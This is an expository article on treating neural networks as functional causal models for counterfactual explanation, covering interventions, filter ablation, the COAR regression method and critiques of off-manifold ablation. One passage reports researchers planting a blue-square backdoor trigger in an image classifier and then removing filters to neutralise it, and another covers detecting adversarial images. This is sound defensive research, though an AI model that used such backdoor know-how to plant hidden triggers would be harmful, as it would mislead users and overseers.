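# Counterfactual explanations of neural networks using functional causal models

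## How a neural network becomes a causal model

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small calculations. Each calculation multiplies some numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task. Anyone who has the weights can follow every step from input to output, but there may be billions of steps, and following them rarely shows why the network gave one output rather than another.

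Counterfactual explanations state what a network would have output if something had been different, for instance if one part had been missing or had followed another rule. To make such statements exact, researchers treat the network as a functional causal model, also called a structural causal model or structural equation model. This is a set of equations, each of which calculates one variable from its direct causes and possibly noise. An analyst changes one equation, leaves the others alone and recalculates the output. The technique comes from general work on causation, much of it by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

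Networks that do very different jobs can be treated as causal models. An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each category, such as cat or truck. A generator turns a list of numbers, called latent variables, into a picture or other data. A policy takes the observations of a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, and outputs the agent's action. A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment.

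### Equations, graphs and interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces functional causal models using a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. If the meat is on the grill, the flame determines how well it cooks. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

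The knob, the connection, the igniter and the presence of meat are exogenous variables, meaning their values come from outside the model. The equations determine the other three. The model's graph has an arrow to each variable from every variable in its equation. The graph contains less information than the equations because it shows that the flame depends on the igniter, but not how.

An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the others as they are. Setting the flame to low, for example, replaces the flame's equation with "flame = 1". The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3 because the change follows only the arrows that lead out of the flame. Each equation assigns a value to an effect based on its causes, so it can't be reversed to conclude that rare meat would have turned down the knob.

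Each equation has the form Xᵢ = fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ), where Paᵢ is the set of direct causes, or "parents", of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ is noise that sums up everything the model leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that Pearl takes each equation to describe a separate mechanism that one could disrupt without disturbing the others. This is a bold assumption about an economy, but it holds by construction for a neural network, because a few lines of code can overwrite one intermediate value without changing any weights.

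The fit is closest for a feed-forward network, where the calculation runs in one direction through a series of layers. Layer k computes

aₖ = σ(Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

Here aₖ is the list of activations in that layer, which are the values its components take on a particular input. Wₖ holds the weights, bₖ holds added constants called biases, and σ is a simple function such as "replace negative numbers with zero". The input a₀ is exogenous, the activations are the internal variables, and the layers supply the equations. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, both describe this translation, which they obtain without estimating anything.

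The analyst still has to decide how finely to divide the network. Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, note that the variables can be single filters (the small pattern detectors inside many image networks), with an arrow from every filter in one layer to every filter in the next. The variables can also be whole layers, which makes the graph a chain. A component is whatever the analyst treats as one variable or equation.

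A causal model built from a neural network describes only the network. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) does not claim that a network has recovered real-world causes. If a bank's network scores loan applications, the model's equations give the score that a higher income would have produced, but not whether a higher income would have made the applicant more likely to repay.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that people in an obvious sense already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but that these facts do not convey the principles behind its behaviour. The difficulty is choosing which equations to replace and what to replace them with. Geiger and colleagues distinguish a hard intervention, which replaces an equation with a constant, from a soft intervention, which replaces it with a new function. Removing a component is usually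 a hard intervention that sets the component's contribution to zero, to an average or to a value from another input. Redesigning a component is a soft intervention that gives it a different equation, so it still responds to its inputs.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two internal components and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- y = 2h₁ − h₂

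The answer is "yes" if y exceeds 1 and "no" otherwise. On the input (3, 1) both components have the activation 2, so y = 4 − 2 = 2. On (5, 1) both have the activation 4, so y = 8 − 4 = 4. The answer is "yes" both times. To find out what h₁ contributed, replace its equation and leave the other two alone:

| Equation for h₁ | y on (3, 1) | Answer | y on (5, 1) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2), the original | 2 | yes | 4 | yes |
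| 0 | −2 | no | −4 | no |
| 1 | 0 | no | −2 | no |
| max(0, x₁ − 2) | 0 | no | 2 | yes |

Setting h₁ to zero leaves only the negative contribution of h₂, and both answers become "no". Fixing h₁ at 1 also changes both answers to "no". The activation of h₁ on the input (2, 1) is 1, so this is also an activation swap, in which the network runs on one input while a component keeps the value it had on another. An analyst may conclude from either intervention that both answers depended on h₁.

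The redesign makes h₁ ignore x₂ but still respond to x₁. The network then no longer outputs "yes" on (3, 1), but it still does on (5, 1). So h₁'s response to x₂ was necessary for the "yes" on (3, 1) but not for the one on (5, 1).

For any single input, a redesigned component in a feed-forward network computes one number, so replacing the component with that constant would have the same effect. On (3, 1), the redesign gives max(0, 3 − 2) = 1, which is indistinguishable from the constant 1. Fixing h₁ at 3 would also have preserved the second "yes". Unlike a constant, the redesign is a rule that gives the component's value for every input, including untried inputs.

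Asiaee proves that fixing a component at a constant c has exactly the same effect as deleting it and adding c times its outgoing weights to the next layer's biases, provided that layer only multiplies by weights and adds biases before applying its function. The network with that component fixed is therefore equivalent to a smaller network that could be built and run. In the example, fixing h₁ at 1 reduces the network to y = 2 − h₂.

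### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) summarizes the three levels into which Pearl sorts questions about a system. Association concerns which values tend to occur together in passively recorded data. Intervention concerns what would happen across a population if someone made a change. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular observed case under an intervention, with that case's noise and inputs held fixed.

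The small network shows how much the first two levels can differ. The weight of h₂ in the output equation is −1, so raising h₂ by one while holding h₁ fixed lowers y by one. But when the input changes from (3, 1) to (5, 1), h₂ and y both rise from 2 to 4, and anyone who only recorded activations would conclude that h₂ favours "yes".

The answer to a question at the second level depends on the population of inputs, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the causal model of a network as the network together with a distribution of inputs. For example, if the population consists of the two inputs above in equal proportion, the answer under the redesign would be "yes" half the time. That frequency could differ for another population.

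A counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise that was present in the observed case. Pearl's name for this step is abduction.
2. Change the equation (action).
3. Recompute everything that depends on it (prediction).

The first step separates the third level, counterfactuals, from the second, interventions. An intervention at the population level draws new noise from its usual distribution, while a counterfactual keeps the noise that fits what actually happened. Pawlowski and colleagues stress that finding this noise requires working backwards from the observation. In their models of brain scans, this is the hard part, and they train networks to do it.

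The first step is trivial for most classifiers. As Asiaee points out, a trained network normally contains no randomness once the input is given. The analyst has the input, so there is nothing left to infer. Each altered figure in the table above is therefore a full counterfactual, even though producing it took only the second and third steps.

When a network samples its output, the first step, inferring the unobserved noise, becomes necessary again. Suppose the answer is "yes" when y + u exceeds 1, where u is a random number drawn uniformly between −2 and 2. On the input (3, 1), where y = 2, the network outputs "yes". If h₁ had been fixed at 1, y would have been 0, and the output would have been "yes" only if u exceeded 1. A fresh draw would exceed 1 with probability 1/4. But the observed "yes" implies that u was above −1, and one third of the range from −1 to 2 lies above 1, so the counterfactual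 probability of "yes" is 1/3. If the program had stored u, the counterfactual output could be computed with certainty. Many policies choose actions randomly in this way, and language models usually sample each next word, so the analyst must either save the draws or infer them.

### Removing a part, retraining, and changing the input

The question "What if this component were missing?" can refer to two different experiments. "Counterfactual explanation" most often refers to a third, which leaves the components unchanged.

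In the experiment described so far, the analyst removes a component and freezes everything else, so the result concerns the network as it stands. A known weakness of this experiment is that the removal may put the network into a state that no input would ever produce. Bleher raises this problem about zeroing in particular.

The alternative is to remove the component, retrain the network and see how well it performs. Narendra and colleagues describe this as the standard form of ablation (removal) testing and object that it takes a lot of computation, sometimes too much to be practical. Their own method needs no retraining. Retraining also tests whether a network can learn to do without the component, not whether the original network relied on it. Suppose we delete h₁ from the small network and retraining changes the one weight left in the output equation from −1 to 1. Then y = h₂, and the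 outputs on the two inputs are still 2 and 4. An experimenter who saw only this result would call h₁ dispensable, even though the original network relied on it for both answers. The two networks would differ on an input such as (1, 5), where the original gives 8 and the retrained version gives 0.

Asiaee found the same thing at a realistic scale. The experiment used several methods to choose which components to prune from the last block of DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier, and then gave every pruned network the same further training. All the networks, including those pruned at random, ended within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy of 84.62 per cent, so accuracy after retraining was almost useless for telling which components had mattered.

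The third experiment changes the input until the decision changes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, made this the usual meaning of "counterfactual explanation". Their example is a person whom a lender turned down on an income of £30,000 and who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. An ideal explanation of this type describes the closest possible world, meaning the smallest change that yields the other outcome. The search looks for an alternative input x′ that keeps the quantity

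λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. The first term penalises any gap between the model's output f(x′) and the desired output y′, the second penalises distance from the actual input x, and λ sets the balance between them. The closest world is not always the most helpful one, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several alternatives that differ from one another, since a person may be able to change one circumstance and not another.

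For the small network on (3, 1), measuring distance as the total change in the two inputs, the closest input that gives "no" is (3, ⅔). The explanation would be that if x₂ had been ⅔ instead of 1, the answer would have been "no". This is correct, and it leaves out h₁ and h₂ by design. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that help people understand, contest or change a decision without seeing inside the model, which companies may wish to keep secret and most people could not interpret anyway. They compare their method with Pearl's "mini-surgeries" on equations, but it changes only the exogenous variables. Finding out what a particular component does requires intervening inside the network.

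### Whether such explanations are causal

The philosophical basis for this approach is interventionism, which James Woodward worked out in most detail. On this view, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while the other variables in the set stay fixed at some values. The choice of set matters for networks. In the example, x₂ is a direct cause of y if the set contains only the inputs and output, but not if it also contains h₁ and h₂, because x₂ affects y only through them.

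The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Woodward's four conditions for an intervention on X that tests whether X causes Y. The intervention alone must determine X. It must not reach Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens in a drug trial when patients improve because they expect to. It must not result from something that affects Y by another route. And it must leave Y's other causes undisturbed, apart from those on the path through X. Medical researchers work hard to approximate these conditions, whereas overwriting one activation in a computer's memory satisfies them with almost no effort. Critics have long complained that the account is circular, since "intervention" is already a causal notion. Defenders usually concede that the account does not reduce causation to anything else, but add that testing whether X causes Y requires knowledge only of other causal relations, not of that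 one.

Philosophers have examined whether explanations of the loan type reveal causes in Woodward's sense, with mixed results. Suppose an explanation changes income and savings together. If we treat the pair as one variable, intervening on it flips the decision, so the pair is a cause. Each member is then at least part of a cause, if the search made no unnecessary changes. To that extent, the explanation gives causal understanding.

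A search for the closest change can miss other causes, so its explanation may be incomplete. On (3, 1), it identifies only x₂, although lowering x₁ from 3 to 2 would also have changed the answer to "no". Such an omission matters to a loan applicant who suspects that race affected the decision. A lender could choose a distance measure that always treats a change of race as a distant one, and race would then never appear in the explanation. Finding every cause requires ignoring closeness and intervening on every variable and every combination of variables. Twenty features already have more than a million combinations, and a network has far more than 20 components.

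Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, doubts that the word "cause" belongs here. Buijsman argues that a machine-learning system is an abstract object, whether we describe it as a mathematical function or as software. Causal processes occur on the chip that runs it, but when the chip malfunctions or the code contains a bug, we say that the implementation went wrong, which presupposes that the system is distinct from its implementation. On this view, explanations of such systems show counterfactual dependence without causation, much as some explanations in mathematics do. Buijsman finds that interventions still make sense, because a change to an input, a training set or an internal part can meet Woodward's conditions with the word "cause" removed.

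The non-causal reading does not easily account for the direction of explanation. Causes explain effects and not the reverse, but a mathematical equation can be solved either way. One proposed answer is that many inputs would produce a given output, so no definite counterfactual runs from output to input. Buijsman rejects this because search methods like that of Wachter and colleagues can return a single closest input for a chosen output once someone has specified the distance measure. Buijsman instead appeals to the order of execution. Any implementation computes earlier values first and uses them to determine later ones, so a change to one step affects later steps but never earlier ones.

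The arrows of a functional causal model record this same order, so the dispute does not affect the calculations. Both sides would fill in the table for h₁ with the same numbers. They would disagree about a faulty memory chip that turned a "yes" into a "no". An engineer would rightly say that the fault caused the answer, but the three equations contain no variable for the fault.

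## Removing filters and other parts from image classifiers

Image classifiers were among the first networks that researchers treated as functional causal models. Most were convolutional networks, whose natural components are filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across a picture, or across the output of earlier filters, and produces a high number wherever a certain pattern appears. Its activation is a grid of numbers, one for each position. Setting all of these numbers to zero removes the filter.

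### A substitute for the whole network

In 2018 Narendra and colleagues set out to measure how much each filter contributes to a classifier's accuracy. They used three networks, VGG19, ResNet-32 and the much smaller LeNet-5, all trained to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories. They took the causal graph directly from each network but replaced the network's equations with simpler ones fitted to approximate them. They then studied this simplified model instead of the network itself.

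A regression needs single numbers, so they first reduced each filter's activation to its Frobenius norm. This squares every entry m of the grid M, adds up the squares and takes the square root:

‖M‖ = √(Σ m²)

The norm is zero only if every entry is zero, so setting the norm to zero represents removing the filter. The norm measures how strongly the filter responds but not where. A grid whose only nonzero entry is a 5 has a norm of 5 whether the 5 is in the top left or bottom right corner, though later layers may treat the two grids very differently.

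Next, Narendra and colleagues gave each filter an equation by fitting linear regressions that predict its norm from the norms of all the filters in the layer before. A table giving the probability of every outcome for every combination of causes would have been too large. Even if filters could only be on or off, the 256 filters that feed one layer of VGG19 would have 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷.

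The data came from running pictures through the real network. For each layer, the researchers also set a random 10 per cent of the filters to zero and recorded how later layers responded. These removals matter because many filters' outputs rise and fall together on ordinary pictures, so a regression fitted only to those pictures could attribute one filter's effect to another.

They ranked the filters by setting one norm at a time to zero in the substitute, recalculating everything downstream and measuring how much accuracy fell. In VGG19's first layer, filters 15, 11 and 20 ranked as the most important and filters 8, 55 and 10 as the least.

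The ranking is only as good as the substitute. As a check, Narendra and colleagues used the fitted equations alone to classify the pictures, with these results:

| Network | Accuracy of the real network | Accuracy of the substitute | Smallest possible share of pictures with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.910 | 0.902 | 0.8% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.924 | 0.727 | 19.7% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.706 | 0.830 | 12.4% |

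The last column follows from the other two because the share of images on which two models give different answers must be at least as large as the difference in their accuracy.

Narendra and colleagues called these accuracies "reasonable and satisfactory". That is generous for ResNet-32, and for LeNet-5 accuracy is the wrong measure. A simplified model should be judged by its fidelity, meaning how well it predicts what the real network does under intervention. LeNet-5 misclassifies 29 per cent of the pictures, and a faithful simplified model would make the same mistakes. Instead, the simplified model is right and LeNet-5 is wrong on at least 12.4 per cent of all the pictures. Using the simplified model to explain one of those pictures would mean explaining an answer that LeNet-5 did not give.

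Even the close match for VGG19 doesn't show that the network and its substitute get the same pictures right. If they made their mistakes on entirely different pictures, they would disagree on almost 19 per cent of all the pictures. The check also compared the two models intact, whereas the ranking depends on what happens after a part is removed.

In an even simpler version, Narendra and colleagues recorded only whether each filter's norm fell below a threshold. Their best equations predicted this correctly 98.7 per cent of the time on average, yet the substitute as a whole classified pictures less accurately than random guessing. A good fit for each equation therefore does not guarantee an accurate substitute. The researchers suspected that reducing a grid to one bit had lost too much information. Small errors may also have built up as each fitted layer fed the next.

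Zeroing a filter in the frozen network takes one line of code and no retraining, so Narendra and colleagues did not need to fit a substitute to avoid retraining. VGG19 has about 5,500 filters, so testing each one on 10,000 pictures takes 55 million runs of a fairly small network, and the answers are exact for those pictures. The substitute also cannot predict the results of retraining without a filter, which can be very different from the results of zeroing it. In some networks that label the items of a sequence, *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) found roughly a tenfold difference between removing a component and retraining without it.

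A substitute is worth fitting if its variables are easier to understand than filters, or if there are too many possible removals to try them all.

### Concepts and inputs as variables

In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) looked for variables that people could understand by inserting autoencoders at several points in a classifier. An autoencoder is a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. They trained the autoencoders to produce a small number of smooth "feature images" and, above all, to leave the classifier's answer unchanged. They then zeroed each feature image with probability 0.1, recorded the effects and fitted a causal model in which the features at each level depend only on those at the level before. They expected that zeroing features would be less likely to put the network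 into a state that no picture could produce than changing activations directly. In a VGG16 network that detected pedestrians, a feature that seemed to trace a person's outline had an expected causal effect of 0.097. This is the average change in the output's probability when an intervention sets the feature, compared with no intervention. A feature that seemed to respond to feet had an effect of only 0.0007, and Harradon and colleagues suggested that visible feet may matter little to the classifier. This interpretation depends on the fitted model and on the labels "outline" and "feet", which they chose by looking at pictures with similar feature images.

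*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) instead eliminated the internal components by substituting each layer's equations into the next until the output depended directly on the inputs. It defined the average causal effect of setting input xᵢ to a value α as E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline, where "do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention. The first term is the average output when xᵢ equals α and the other inputs vary as they do in the training data. The baseline is the average of that quantity over all the values xᵢ might take. The calculation assumes that inputs do not cause one another, so changing one leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. In one test, a network classified artificial sequences in which only the first three entries mattered. The method found that the third entry had no effect, and the network had in fact learned to ignore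 it. Replacing that entry with random noise in a million sequences changed no predictions, compared with 1,956 for the first entry and 9 for the second. Integrated Gradients, an established method that adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a reference input to the actual one, had wrongly attributed an effect to the third entry. The paper left convolutional networks to future work. *Contrastive ACE* (2021) later used its measure in training models to cope with unfamiliar kinds of data.

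### Predicting the effect of many removals

VGG19's filters form about 15 million pairs and vastly more groups of three or more. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) presents a way to predict the result of removing any group of components after trying only a random sample of groups.

They started from the component counterfactual function, f(z, C′), which gives the network's output on an example z after removing a set of components C′. Each value is a counterfactual about one example. For classifiers, they measured the output as the margin, which is the score for the correct category minus the highest score for any wrong one. The answer is correct when the margin is positive.

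The method, called COAR (component attribution via regression), has two steps for each picture:

1. Remove a random set of components, record the margin, put the components back and repeat many times with new sets.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which components were present.

The fitted model has the form

g(C′) = b + Σ wᵢ

where the sum covers every component that is still in place. The coefficient wᵢ estimates what component i contributes to the margin for that picture. To predict the effect of removing a group, one simply subtracts the group's coefficients.

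One of the networks was a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet. Each run removed 5 per cent of the filters, or 1,136, and there were 100,000 runs per picture. Each filter was therefore removed in about 5,000 runs per picture, each time with a different set of others, so the regression can separate its effect from theirs.

This is a much cruder causal model than the substitute Narendra and colleagues built. It has one equation per picture, with an arrow from each component's on/off switch to the output and no arrows between components. It cannot predict how removing one filter would change another filter's activation, or what a redesigned filter would do. But it has no intermediate layers through which errors can build up.

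Shah and colleagues also ran the test that was missing in 2018. They removed new random groups of components from the real network and compared the resulting margins with the predictions. The table gives the correlation between the two, averaged across examples, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. Each test removed the same share of components as was removed during fitting.

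| Network | Task | Components | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 pictures | 2,306 filters | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet pictures | 22,720 filters | 0.65 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Household objects, some with misleading text | 82,944 rows of weights | about 0.7 |
| GPT-2 | Next word in short stories | 64,512 rows of weights | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 55,552 blocks of ten rows | 0.66 |

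CLIP matches pictures with written descriptions, and GPT-2 and Phi-2 are language models. All three are transformers, and most of their layers have no filters, so Shah and colleagues used rows of the weight matrices as components.

They compared COAR with four other ways of scoring components. The most obvious is to remove each component on its own, measure the change and add up the changes for a group. This method did best of the four on ResNet-50, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the real margins, compared with 0.65 for COAR. Another method estimates the effect of each removal from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. The remaining two, neuron conductance and internal influence, adapt Integrated Gradients to internal components, and their predictions correlated poorly with the real results in all three main image experiments.

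A correlation of 0.65 means that the predictions account for only about 42 per cent (0.65 squared) of the variation in the margin for a typical picture. Correlation also ignores scale. It would be perfect even if every predicted change were half the real one, so a high correlation does not show that COAR gets the size of an effect right.

The method also requires considerable computation. At 100,000 runs per picture, covering ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures takes five billion runs. Shah and colleagues found that using a fifth as many runs lowered the correlation on CIFAR-10 only from 0.7 to 0.65.

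### What a sum can and cannot capture

A linear model assumes that each component adds a fixed amount, whatever else is present. Real networks often break this assumption. Suppose that one filter detects wheels and another detects windows, and that together they raise the margin for "truck" by 4, but neither has any effect alone. The linear model that best fits all four combinations predicts a contribution of 3 with both filters present, 1 with either one and −1 with neither. It correctly gives the filters equal importance, but each prediction is off by 1. Adding up the effects of single removals is less accurate here, because removing either filter lowers the margin by 4, so the sum predicts that removing both would lower it by 8, when the actual drop is 4.

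In practice, COAR weighs the four cases unequally. When each run removes 5 per cent of the components, the window filter is present 95 per cent of the time, and the wheel filter's coefficient is about 3.8. If a filter worked only when 20 particular other components were present, all 20 would be present in about 36 per cent of runs, and the filter's coefficient would shrink to about 36 per cent of the effect of removing it from the intact network. A COAR coefficient therefore describes a component's average effect in a network missing a small share of its other components, and it depends on the size of that share.

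The experimental results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, the coefficients were fitted with 10 per cent of the filters removed, and the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.70 when the test removed 12.5 per cent and to 0.68 when it removed 15 per cent. On ImageNet, coefficients fitted with 5 per cent missing better predicted the effects of small removals, while those fitted with 10 per cent missing were better for large ones.

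Extra terms for pairs would capture the wheels and windows exactly, but ResNet-50's filters form 258 million pairs, too many to estimate from the 100,000 runs without further assumptions. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the linear form as a concession to this complexity that leaves out the relationships between components. Shah and colleagues suggested decision trees and other non-linear models as a next step. They also acknowledged that using zeros as replacement values pushes activations outside their normal range, though halving the activations instead gave similar coefficients.

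### Choosing removals that change an answer

If the coefficients predict what a removal will do, they can also help to find a removal that does something useful. To change a network's behaviour on some target pictures without disturbing the rest, Shah and colleagues calculated coefficients for a few target pictures and a few reference pictures. For each component they then computed

τ = (average w on targets − average w on references) / standard error of the difference

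A strongly negative τ means the component lowers the margin on the targets much more than on the references. Removing the components with the most negative values should therefore improve performance on the targets, and removing those with the most positive values should reduce it.

They began with single mistakes. ResNet-50 had labelled a picture of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard, and removing three filters corrected it. They could correct every misclassified picture in the ImageNet validation set in this way, one at a time, with a median loss of no more than 0.2 per cent in overall accuracy. Four further experiments covered larger groups of pictures:

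| Aim | Components removed | Accuracy on targets | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ResNet-50 forget "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% → 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Recognise waterbirds on land | 210 of 22,720 | 64% → 83% | Average accuracy preserved |
| Recognise blond hair on men | 26 of 22,720 | 47% → 85% | Overall accuracy down 5% |
| Ignore a planted blue square | 25 (about 1%) | 37% → 84% | Change of at most 1% |

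In the two middle rows, the classifier had learned a shortcut. Its training pictures mostly showed waterbirds against water and blond hair on women, so it did badly on the exceptions. The figures in these rows give its accuracy on the worst-performing group. Shah and colleagues had planted a backdoor by adding the blue square to half the training pictures of airplanes, so the network tended to call anything with a blue square an airplane.

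A fifth experiment dealt with CLIP, which can mistake a household object for a taxi if someone sticks the word "taxi" on it. Removing 300 of its 82,944 components raised accuracy on pictures with computer-added text from 51 to 89 per cent. The same edit raised accuracy from 54 to 86 per cent on photographs of objects with real labels, although these photographs were not used to choose the components.

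These results are stronger evidence than the correlations because they come from running the altered networks. The edits can work even if the linear model predicts margins inaccurately, as long as it puts the right components at the ends of the ranking. They also needed few examples, such as 10 pictures from each group for the waterbirds. Shah and colleagues also used separate validation pictures, though, to choose how many components to remove based on accuracy.

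A successful edit shows that the behaviour depended on the removed components, but does not show what they detect. In the backdoor experiment, heat maps suggested that the 25 filters did respond to the blue square. Other filters could not be given a single label, because the pictures on which they contributed most had little in common. Earlier work on language models had found that knowing where a fact is stored does not necessarily help to edit it. Shah and colleagues took their results as support for the opposite view, but conceded that removal is probably not the best way to edit a network.

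### Detecting attacks and mapping layers

In *CausAdv*, Debbi (2024) removed filters to detect adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered almost invisibly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Debbi removed each filter in the last convolutional layer in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted category fell. This gives every picture a profile with one number per filter. The profile of a genuine picture should resemble that of a typical member of the same category, whereas the classifier may have relied on an unusual combination of filters to categorize an altered picture.

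In the main ImageNet test, Debbi compared each picture's profile with those of 1,000 prototypes, one for each category. If the predicted category was not among the five closest matches, the detector flagged the picture as an attack. It caught between 66 and 100 per cent of altered pictures, depending on the type of attack. It also wrongly flagged 29.82 per cent of 6,000 genuine pictures. On CIFAR-10, with a slightly different rule, the false alarm rate was 10.14 per cent.

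The detector's false alarm rate on ImageNet would make it hard to use. Debbi tested it on equal numbers of genuine and altered pictures, and for most attacks about three quarters of its alarms were correct. If only one picture in a hundred were altered, and the detector caught 91 per cent of those but also flagged 30 per cent of genuine pictures, about 97 per cent of its alarms would be false.

The perfect detection rate for an attack called the basic iterative method may have a simpler explanation than Debbi's. Removing any single filter left the probability unchanged for the attacked pictures, and Debbi concluded that these pictures lacked causal features. But a strong attack can push the winning score so far ahead that the probability is practically 1. If the lead is 30 and removing a filter cuts it to 25, the probability still differs from 1 by only about one part in a hundred billion,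 which standard computer arithmetic may round away. The filter would then appear to have no effect, even though it had a large effect on the score. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring margins.

Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, built coarser causal maps whose variables are groups of layers. Their system, TRACER, replaces parts of the input with a neutral value and records every layer's activations. It then measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly neighbouring layers represent the same set of inputs. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, TRACER merges the layers into one node of the map, on the grounds that the later layer adds little. Diallo and colleagues also used this method to find redundant layers and compress networks.

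TRACER intervenes only on the input, so its map is weaker evidence than removing the layers would provide. Two layers can be 99 per cent similar while the remaining 1 per cent determines which of two categories the classifier chooses. Testing whether a layer is dispensable requires bypassing it and checking whether the classifier's answers change.

### Component attribution since 2024

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) later applied the regression method to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. For each example, it removed a random 75 per cent of the model's heads, 10,000 times, then fitted a linear model to 80 per cent of the results and tested it on the rest. Removing so many heads changes what the coefficients mean. If a head works only alongside one other head,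 that other head is present in a quarter of the runs, so the first head's coefficient is a quarter of the effect of removing it from the intact model.

When one component is removed, others can compensate for it, and removing components one at a time misses this interaction, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also describes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses it by removing a known set of heads and measuring how much more each remaining head matters as a result. In a test of identifying backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

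In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of filters that act together in image classifiers. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they used Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each filter in selected parts of ResNet-50 contributed to the network's highest score. They then trained an autoencoder to describe these contributions as combinations of a limited number of recurring groups. Many of the groups corresponded to particular image categories, even though the autoencoder never saw the category labels.

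Melander and colleagues then tested the groups by removing filters. For the category "black widow", they took the two most closely linked groups and removed the top 2 per cent of filters. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while other categories were largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected filters, the network could accurately recognise only black widows. Groups based on contributions worked better than groups based on activations, and fewer filters had to be removed before the network stopped recognising a category. A highly active filter can still count against the final answer, and its activation alone does not show this.

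This success is compatible with the poor results that Shah and colleagues had with Integrated Gradients on the same type of network, because the two tests measured different things. Shah and colleagues tested how well the method predicted the effect of removing more than a thousand randomly chosen filters, most of which have little to do with the picture. Melander and colleagues needed only to identify the few filters that matter most to a category, and a method can do that well while predicting random removals badly.

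## When removing a part gives a misleading answer

Nobody knows in advance what each filter in a large classifier does, so it is hard to tell when a removal experiment has misled the analyst. Small networks with known workings make such mistakes visible. Bleher set the weights of one by hand so that it names the quadrant in which a point (x₁, x₂) lies. Each of the four neurons in its first layer responds to one sign of one coordinate:

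- n₁ = max(0, x₁)
- n₂ = max(0, −x₁)
- n₃ = max(0, −x₂)
- n₄ = max(0, x₂)

The second layer has one neuron for each quadrant, and the most active one gives the answer. The neuron for the upper right quadrant is

n₅ = max(0, n₁ + n₄ − 1.25n₂ − 1.25n₃)

and n₆, n₇ and n₈ follow the same pattern for the upper left, lower left and lower right.

### States that no input can produce

On the input (3, 2.5), n₁ is 3, n₄ is 2.5 and n₅ is 5.5. The other neurons are zero, so the answer is "upper right". If an analyst removes n₅ by setting it to zero, all four quadrant neurons are zero and the network gives no answer. But no input could have produced this state, because n₁ = 3 and n₄ = 2.5 occur together only on the input (3, 2.5), where n₅ is 5.5.

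Bleher uses the term "neural manifold" for the set of states that inputs can produce. Training adjusts a network's later layers only to states on the manifold, so the way they behave in other states may not show what they normally do. The risk is greatest when several neurons represent something jointly, because changing one of them can produce a pattern that the later layers no longer respond to.

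Zeroing doesn't always have this effect. Setting n₁ to zero instead makes n₅ and n₆ both 2.5, the same state that the input (0, 2.5) produces.

Bleher's alternative, coherent counterfactual ablation, changes the input instead of overwriting an activation. It moves the input gradually, always making the smallest change that lowers the chosen neuron's activation at the required rate, until that activation reaches zero. The network's equations stay the same, so each state along the way is one that some input produces. For n₅ on the input (3, 2.5), both coordinates decrease by the same amount until the input reaches (0.5, 0). The input then crosses into the lower right quadrant and stops near (0.30, −0.24), where n₅ is zero, n₈ is about 0.55, and the network's answer is "lower right".

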